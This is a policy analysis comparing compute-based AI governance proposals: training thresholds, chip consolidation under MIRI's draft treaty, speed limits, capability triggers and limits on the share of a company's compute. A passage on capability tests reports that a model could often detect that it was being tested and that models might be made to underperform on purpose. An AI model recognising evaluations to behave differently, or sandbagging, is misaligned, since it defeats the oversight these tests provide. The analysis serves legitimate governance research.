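MIRI's ban can't rely on satellites, because a developer could break it in a year with equipment that fits in a shipping container. An authority therefore has to control small clusters as well as large ones. The site for a 10^25 FLOP training run would be about the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to have trouble telling it from an ordinary building.

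Authorities would also have less time to respond to violations of a ban with a low threshold. If an intelligence agency found a secret site of 10,000 H100s a week after it began a run, the developer could already have trained a model that MIRI would forbid, but the run would still be more than three years from reaching 10^27. Authorities enforcing a low threshold would therefore have to find the chips before anyone started using them for training, or rely on the threat of punishment afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse what governments should do once they find a violation.

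### Limits on speed

Inspectors can check compliance with a limit on computing speed before a run begins by counting the chips in a building and looking up how fast they are. Checking the total computation used in a training run requires records of everything the chips have done. ControlAI and Aguirre therefore both set speed limits alongside their training thresholds.

A data centre running at either of the speed limits in *A Narrow Path* would take just over three years to reach the matching training threshold. A developer who obeyed the speed limits at a single site could therefore break the training rules only very slowly, even if nobody tracked the total compute used.

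Satellites can start to detect data centres at roughly the plan's maximum size, about 10,000 H100s, so any larger one should be visible unless somebody hides it. Regulators would probably not spot an unlicensed site just above ControlAI's licensing limit, about 100 H100s, and would have to depend on sales records, supplier reports and informants.

ControlAI's data-centre limit would force companies to break up existing clusters, since OpenAI has already trained a model on more than 100,000 GPUs. Companies might then connect the pieces. Ten data centres at the limit, working together without delays, would reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables list restrictions on connections between chips for MIRI's and Aguirre's plans, but none for ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*.

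Aguirre's upper speed limit applies only to running a model, so Keep the Future Human does not cap the size of a training cluster. It relies on the remote governor to control large clusters.

A company with a million H100s could reach Aguirre's ban threshold in 12 days, so the governor would have to count the compute accurately and withhold permission in time. A cluster slightly too slow to need a governor could break the registration rule in about four months if its owner didn't report the run, but it would need more than 30 years to reach the ban threshold.

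Aguirre's plan therefore depends on secure chips. He would put many of the controls into software and firmware updates at first, but says that robust controls will require new generations of hardware. Scher and colleagues don't trust current chips for monitoring, because owners could refuse an update or break the security. They cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that controls able to withstand a secretly cheating government would take two to five years to develop. Replacing or modifying the chips would take longer. Until then, Aguirre's governor would work best against companies that want to stay within the law.

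### Moving the chips

MIRI's draft agreement would instead require countries to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a facility declared to the international agency, where inspectors could watch it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

Large data centres could stay where they are if the agency could secure them. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move, because inspectors could not watch thousands of small sites. Each country would update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. The agency would supervise the destruction of broken chips, so that nobody could report working ones as scrap.

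Consolidation also addresses the objection that new chips will soon outnumber old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If authorities found 99% of Epoch's 20.2 million chips and the missing 1% were as fast as H100s, they could together perform 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half.

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest sites:

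| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time to 10^24 FLOP at the smallest size |
|---|---|---|
| more than 10,000 | day 1 | 28 hours |
| more than 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days |
| more than 100 | day 100 | 116 days |
| more than 16 | year 2 | 2 years |

The schedule roughly matches the time a cluster just above each size would need to break the ban, except that a site of 10,000 would need only a day. Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so authorities could register the majority quickly. The draft's main text sets a shorter deadline, requiring countries to find and consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days. The two-year schedule, in an appendix, suggests that Scher and colleagues don't expect countries to meet that deadline for the smallest clusters.

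They describe enforcing the 16-chip limit as "likely to be challenging". They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and say finding them may become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible. They expect satellites and electricity records to be of little help in finding clusters of 16, but they don't say that inspectors would be unable to monitor them.

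Governments would rely on what people disclose and what investigators learn. Owners would have to report their clusters, and governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidise the electricity in monitored buildings. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers. Foreign inspectors could compare a country's declarations with manufacturers' sales records and listen to whistleblowers. These methods could work well against a company or a university, which has invoices, technicians and something to lose if caught, but they would work less well against a government that controls the police and chooses who works on the project.

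Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

The 16-chip limit also suits some of MIRI's thresholds better than others. A legal cluster of that size would take two years to reach the main ban, but only about ten weeks to reach 10^23 FLOP, where the ban on post-training begins. Someone could download an old open model and illegally modify it at home without owning enough chips to attract an inspector. Scher and colleagues expect countries to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, but this would do little to stop someone who bought the 16 chips legally.

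### Splitting a run between small sites

A developer could also try to split one large run between clusters that are each too small to monitor. Training methods that work over slow connections are improving, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) warns that developers could use them to avoid rules based on cluster size.

Sixty-four groups of 16 H100s would cost about $32 million at MIRI's price. If the groups could work together without losing time, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 11 days. Slow connections would lengthen the run considerably, but it would still be faster than using a single group unless it took two years.

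To prevent this, MIRI's draft defines a cluster broadly. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, linked by fast connections, or networked to work on the same task. The draft also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster to that of 16 H100s and bans research into training methods that would let developers avoid monitored facilities. Rahman recommends similar memory limits, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

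These rules make the 64 groups illegal, but an inspector who visited one group would see a permitted cluster. The authorities would need to learn that the same organisation controlled the others, or that the groups were exchanging data, to discover the violation. Investigators could look for a common buyer in the sales records, which is easier if the organisation bought the chips recently and under its own name.

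### When a government stops cooperating

Consolidating chips in declared facilities would not stop a government from expelling inspectors and openly using the chips for training. Scher and colleagues accept that allowing the chips to exist would leave little time to react. A government with 100,000 H100s in one declared facility could exceed the threshold of MIRI's ban in under three hours, though reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 116 days.

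If countries destroyed their AI chips and dismantled the factories, Scher and colleagues think it might take a decade or more to rebuild enough to attempt superintelligence. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Because the chips would be concentrated in known buildings, other governments would at least know which sites they would have to shut down. The draft envisages diplomatic pressure and sanctions first, then further action to disrupt a project if those fail. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to act would together be enough to deter a country from trying.

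## Does training compute still track danger well enough?

Even if every developer obeys it, a compute threshold protects people only if the models below it are less dangerous than those above it. That was a reasonable assumption when governments wrote the first thresholds. Pre-training then took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article written with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models, and total training compute measures some of these poorly and others not at all.

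### What the total misses

Reinforcement learning after pre-training is the clearest case of a model improving a lot with little extra training compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and also spends longer on each question. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch thinks the extra training took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would barely have changed the scores. However, some of the gain comes from the longer thinking time, and Epoch isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

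DeepSeek disclosed more, so its R1-Zero model is better evidence. Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

A law can count reasoning compute and still miss its effect. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses a tenth as much for reasoning training. New York counts both stages, but the total is 9.9 × 10^25, just under its threshold of 10^26. The reasoning training adds only 10% to the total, but it may improve the model as much as o1 improved on GPT-4o. A regulator could give reasoning compute extra weight, but Epoch says researchers have a poor understanding of how much each kind of compute contributes, and know even less about how the kinds interact.

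This particular distortion may shrink. In 2025 Epoch estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. At that pace, reasoning training that began with a tenth of pre-training's compute would catch up within about five months, after which it could grow only as fast as the developer's whole budget. A compute total would then again cover most of the training that matters, provided it included post-training. If it followed Heim's 2024 recommendation to leave post-training out, it would cover a shrinking share.

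Computation at the time of use is harder to account for in a training threshold. A model like o1 does better when it has longer to work on a question, so its abilities depend partly on how much its operator is willing to spend. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses the example of SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month OpenAI released an early version of o1 and a much smaller model, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in the same fields.

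Tools also add abilities without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a model much better at programming by connecting it to other software and databases.

Of the three main plans, only Keep the Future Human limits how fast anyone may run a model, at 10^20 FLOP/s. That limit is high enough that a system could use 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP on a single problem in an hour, about an eighth of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

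A model can also benefit from compute spent on another model, most clearly through distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that GPT-4o wrote, and generating that text took the equivalent of about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning also often uses a separate reward model to score answers, and the usual totals leave out the compute needed to build it. Aguirre's rule of counting everything that feeds into a model would include most of this compute, but it would have to be traced.

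Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that any counting rule has to settle:

- If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated part count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computing its users do become training?
- If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, does a small model built to that design inherit the first model's duties?

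They worry that states would answer these questions differently, so a model could be regulated in one state but not another, and that developers would exploit the differences. They don't claim that the questions are unanswerable.

Models with similar total training compute can also differ greatly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. A developer with few chips can do this mainly by improving algorithms and data faster than its richer rivals, copying their innovations, or training on the output of their models.

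### How good is the evidence?

Most of this evidence comes from striking pairs of models, which were not picked at random. A proper test would count compute the same way for many models, score them all on dangerous abilities, and measure how much of the difference in scores compute explains after controlling for release date. Developers publish too little information for that. Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models relate compute to errors in predicting text, which is not a direct measure of danger. Epoch itself says that the relationship between compute and capability lacks a robust empirical foundation. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no finding in the research literature shows that models above 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

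Yet Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* still calls compute strongly correlated with capability. The two positions are compatible, because compute may rank models well across a thousandfold or millionfold range, while the training method can matter more between two models whose compute is within a factor of ten. If so, a plan can reasonably treat a run of 10^27 FLOP differently from one of 10^25, but it has little basis for treating 1.1 × 10^25 differently from 9 × 10^24.

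The critics' predictions have had mixed results as well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), a working draft from January of that year, argued that growth in pre-training was running into limits. Leading models were using around 15 trillion tokens of text out of a world stock of perhaps 300 trillion, and several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their largest runs. Caputo expected that more companies would then produce frontier models by other means, and that regulators could no longer rely on watching a few leading companies. Since then, the largest known runs have kept growing, to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. His warning about reasoning models has held up better than the idea that runs would stop growing.

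Fixed thresholds become outdated because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Heim thinks regulators sometimes confuse this with the effect of cheaper chips, which let more developers reach 10^25 FLOP but don't make a model trained with that much compute any more capable. Training methods also change quickly. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

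### The case for keeping it

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim wants a threshold only as a first filter before testing, and leaves most harms from everyday uses to other laws. A filter only has to pick out the models worth testing, which is much easier than predicting what they can do. Erben and colleagues list the ways the link has weakened, but still call compute the best available indicator before deployment.

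When a compute threshold is used as a filter, misses are worse than false alarms. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to run some tests, but if a dangerous one, such as a more capable successor to o1-mini, stays below it, nobody checks it. The EU has partly addressed this by letting the Commission designate models under its threshold, but the Commission first has to notice them.

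There is also a reason to expect the largest developers to reach new dangers first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* separates two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. An access effect lets more people train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect gives everyone, including the richest developers, a better model for the same money. Large investors can therefore stay ahead as older capabilities spread. This supports a notification or testing rule that follows the frontier. It gives less support to a permanent ban, because the danger there is that the access effect eventually lets developers below the threshold train the models the ban was meant to prevent.

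The separate limit on post-training that Scher and colleagues propose answers the objection about reinforcement learning, since it would prohibit a repeat of what DeepSeek did with V3. But it would work only until someone finds a more efficient method, and limits on training, even separate ones for each stage, don't restrict thinking time or tool use.

Compute also still has the advantage that it can be estimated before training, while benchmarks need a finished model. A rough advance measure is good enough if errors have small consequences or the threshold leaves a wide margin. MIRI relies on a wide margin. If reasoning training made each FLOP ten times as effective, MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP would permit roughly what a ban at 10^25 used to, which would seriously reduce the margin but not eliminate it. No known model exceeds ControlAI's or Aguirre's caps, so there is nothing to measure their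 margins against, and they depend more on the rules that apply below the cap.

### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect their threshold for a company's annual spending to cover five to ten firms in the United States. They compare such a rule with those for banks and insurers, whose risky products also change faster than the law. Under this rule, a regulator would not need to decide which operations belong to which model. It could also examine things that no model threshold covers, such as how the company protects its algorithmic secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems.

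Duties can increase with company size. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, seems to work this way. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi, who had not yet analysed the whole text, described a full licensing scheme that would apply only above very large revenue and spending thresholds. Licensing companies is a familiar idea, since banks already need licences.

Company spending is a poor trigger for a ban. A government could cap what a company spends on AI, but the same money buys more compute every year, and the cap would not show which runs are too dangerous. It also could not reproduce MIRI's line of 10^24 FLOP, because a run that size costs about $1 million, and a spending threshold that low would cover thousands of ordinary businesses. At 10^27 FLOP, where one run costs $500 million or more at 2024 prices, thresholds based on company size and run size would cover much the same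 developers.

Company-based rules share some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds. They can miss a start-up with little revenue, a government project, or a developer with few chips that trains on a richer rival's outputs.

### Triggers based on measured capability

A capability trigger is based on what a model can do, which is what people worry about. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from more than 40 benchmarks, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

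The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit to devoting a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points, and more after that. Setting such a trigger can involve a lot of guesswork. ptd chose 25% because nuclear plants often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety. To estimate the timing, ptd compares the $700 billion of damage from Chernobyl with the $3 billion to $6 billion from what ptd considers the most damaging AI attack so far, a hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Chernobyl's damage was 117 to 233 times larger, or about seven to eight doublings. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the hack, scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, it reaches the scale of Chernobyl somewhere between 203 and 208.

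Almost no evidence supports converting points into danger. A 5-point rise used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, and ptd treats that as a doubling of danger, though it describes this as heavily simplified. The index also averages many skills, so a model could become much better at attacking computers without its average rising much. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, suggests an index like ECI that focuses on risky abilities such as automating AI research, and includes private tests to make cheating harder.

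Tests can also give the wrong answer. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour weak evidence. A company might also make its model underperform on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested skill and reviewing the company's research for signs of it. Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects argues in ChinaTalk's September 2026 podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

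Capability triggers also give developers a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, because those that do will find more of them, and take on duties sooner, than those that barely look. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) lists five tests for any intervention, one of which is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. A capability trigger passes that test only if the same outside evaluators examine every developer.

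Without such a rule, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to stop training a model that crossed a capability threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as doubting the sense of unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Because the commitment was voluntary, its failure is little evidence about whether a legal threshold would hold.

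Rules can use a model's capability to trigger duties after training, such as reporting, audits or a prohibition on release, as several of ControlAI's and Aguirre's already do. To govern training itself, an authority would have to set the conditions for each model's training based on the previous model's score. A company whose latest model scored above some level would then need permission for any larger run. This works if no single run jumps from a safe score to a dangerous one, which staged licensing also assumes.

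### Limiting the share of compute

Some of the 2026 proposals for slowing AI would limit the share of a company's total chips used to develop more capable models, without limiting the size of individual runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which that share falls from 66% to 20%.

| Use of the company's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, plus customer use that feeds back into training | 66% | 20% |
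| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The main reason for this design is that a company makes progress through experiments as well as its final run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although the final run was smaller. A limit on run size would not cover those experiments or the AI systems that increasingly help carry them out, and people who fear automated AI research worry most about that work. A limit on the share covers pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and trial runs together, so nobody has to decide where one run ends or how much of a teacher model's compute to count. The company can also keep earning money from its existing models. In the example, customers get more than twice as much compute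 as before.

The mechanism starts with disclosure. The company logs every job on its chips, converts the hours into a unit such as H100-equivalents, and classifies each job as capabilities work or not. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor checks the figures. Dean and Larsen would first add this to the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting. They argue that almost any slowdown needs something similar, since a company could otherwise hide or misreport the compute it used to break the rules.

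The AI Futures Project proposed a stricter division in August. At least 70% of compute would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. To avoid arguments about which research counts as safety, companies would have to publish the code and results, so any capabilities work hidden there would also benefit their competitors. That could make the safety work less useful, because companies would hesitate to experiment on their real systems if publishing the work revealed how those systems work. The group therefore suggests starting at 5% and raising the figure once the rules work.

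#### What a share limit gives up

Limiting the share of a company's compute that can go to one training run does not cap the total compute used to train a model. Under a 20% limit, a company with a million H100s could use 200,000 of them on one run. At full speed, that run would reach 10^27 FLOP, the ban threshold in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, in 58 days. Even under a 5% limit, a run could pass MIRI's ban threshold in under six hours.

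A cap on the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research still lets that research grow as the company adds chips. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces the research by a factor of 3.3, but a company that doubled its chips every year would be back where it started after about 1.7 years unless the authority lowered the cap. The size of a training run also depends on how much of its compute the company devotes to it. Epoch AI points out that companies short of new chips could keep increasing their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting a larger part of their existing chips to them. A share cap prevents this.

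The weakest point is classifying which work counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include anything with a positive effect on capabilities, but concede that this definition isn't crisp and leaves many edge cases. They expect companies to be tempted to outsource work or relabel it, even without deliberately lying. They think the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 20% might really be at 26%.

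According to the AI Futures Project, a constant share limit also gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, whereas slowing down matters more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI could help with safety research. The group's ideal is a ceiling on assessed risk, such as a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk ceiling depends on the judgement of risk assessors, and a hostile government could use it against a company it disliked. A share limit is cruder but harder to abuse, since it treats every frontier company alike.

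Economists have begun to study which use of compute should shrink to make room for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can take extra compute for safety from its customers or from capabilities research. In the baseline, moving customers' compute to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. This seems to count against plans like Dean and Larsen's, which give customers more compute. But the regulator in Gan's model may not delay any capability beyond a deadline, which leaves little room for the long delay that supporters of a slowdown want. The results come from a calibrated model, not from observation, and change with its assumptions.

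#### A ladder made of shares

A share limit is easier to apply in tiers than the other alternatives. The lowest tier requires verified disclosure. Higher tiers can cap the share at 20%, then 15% or 5%, and the top tier requires companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which amounts to a pause. If a danger appeared suddenly, the AI Futures Project would start with the pause, because it needs the least preparation, and then replace it with the more flexible share limits.

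The ladder still needs other triggers. An authority has to decide which companies count as frontier developers and when to move up a rung. Spending is a natural test for the first decision, since nobody needs to stop a small start-up from devoting all its chips to research. For the second, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and shift compute towards safety or wider use of existing AI once companies crossed them. The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares of compute as measured capabilities rose.

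Outsiders may be able to check compliance fairly soon. The United Nations paper on verification lists the amount of compute and how it is allocated as things people can verify now or in the near future. This applies best to companies that admit auditors. A share of compute has no meaning for a secret project, because an inspector who doesn't know about its chips can't count them in the total.

Dean and Larsen regard their own plan as temporary. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They argue that governments should use the year to set up something more durable. One of their two examples is MIRI's international agreement, which limits the size of each training run.
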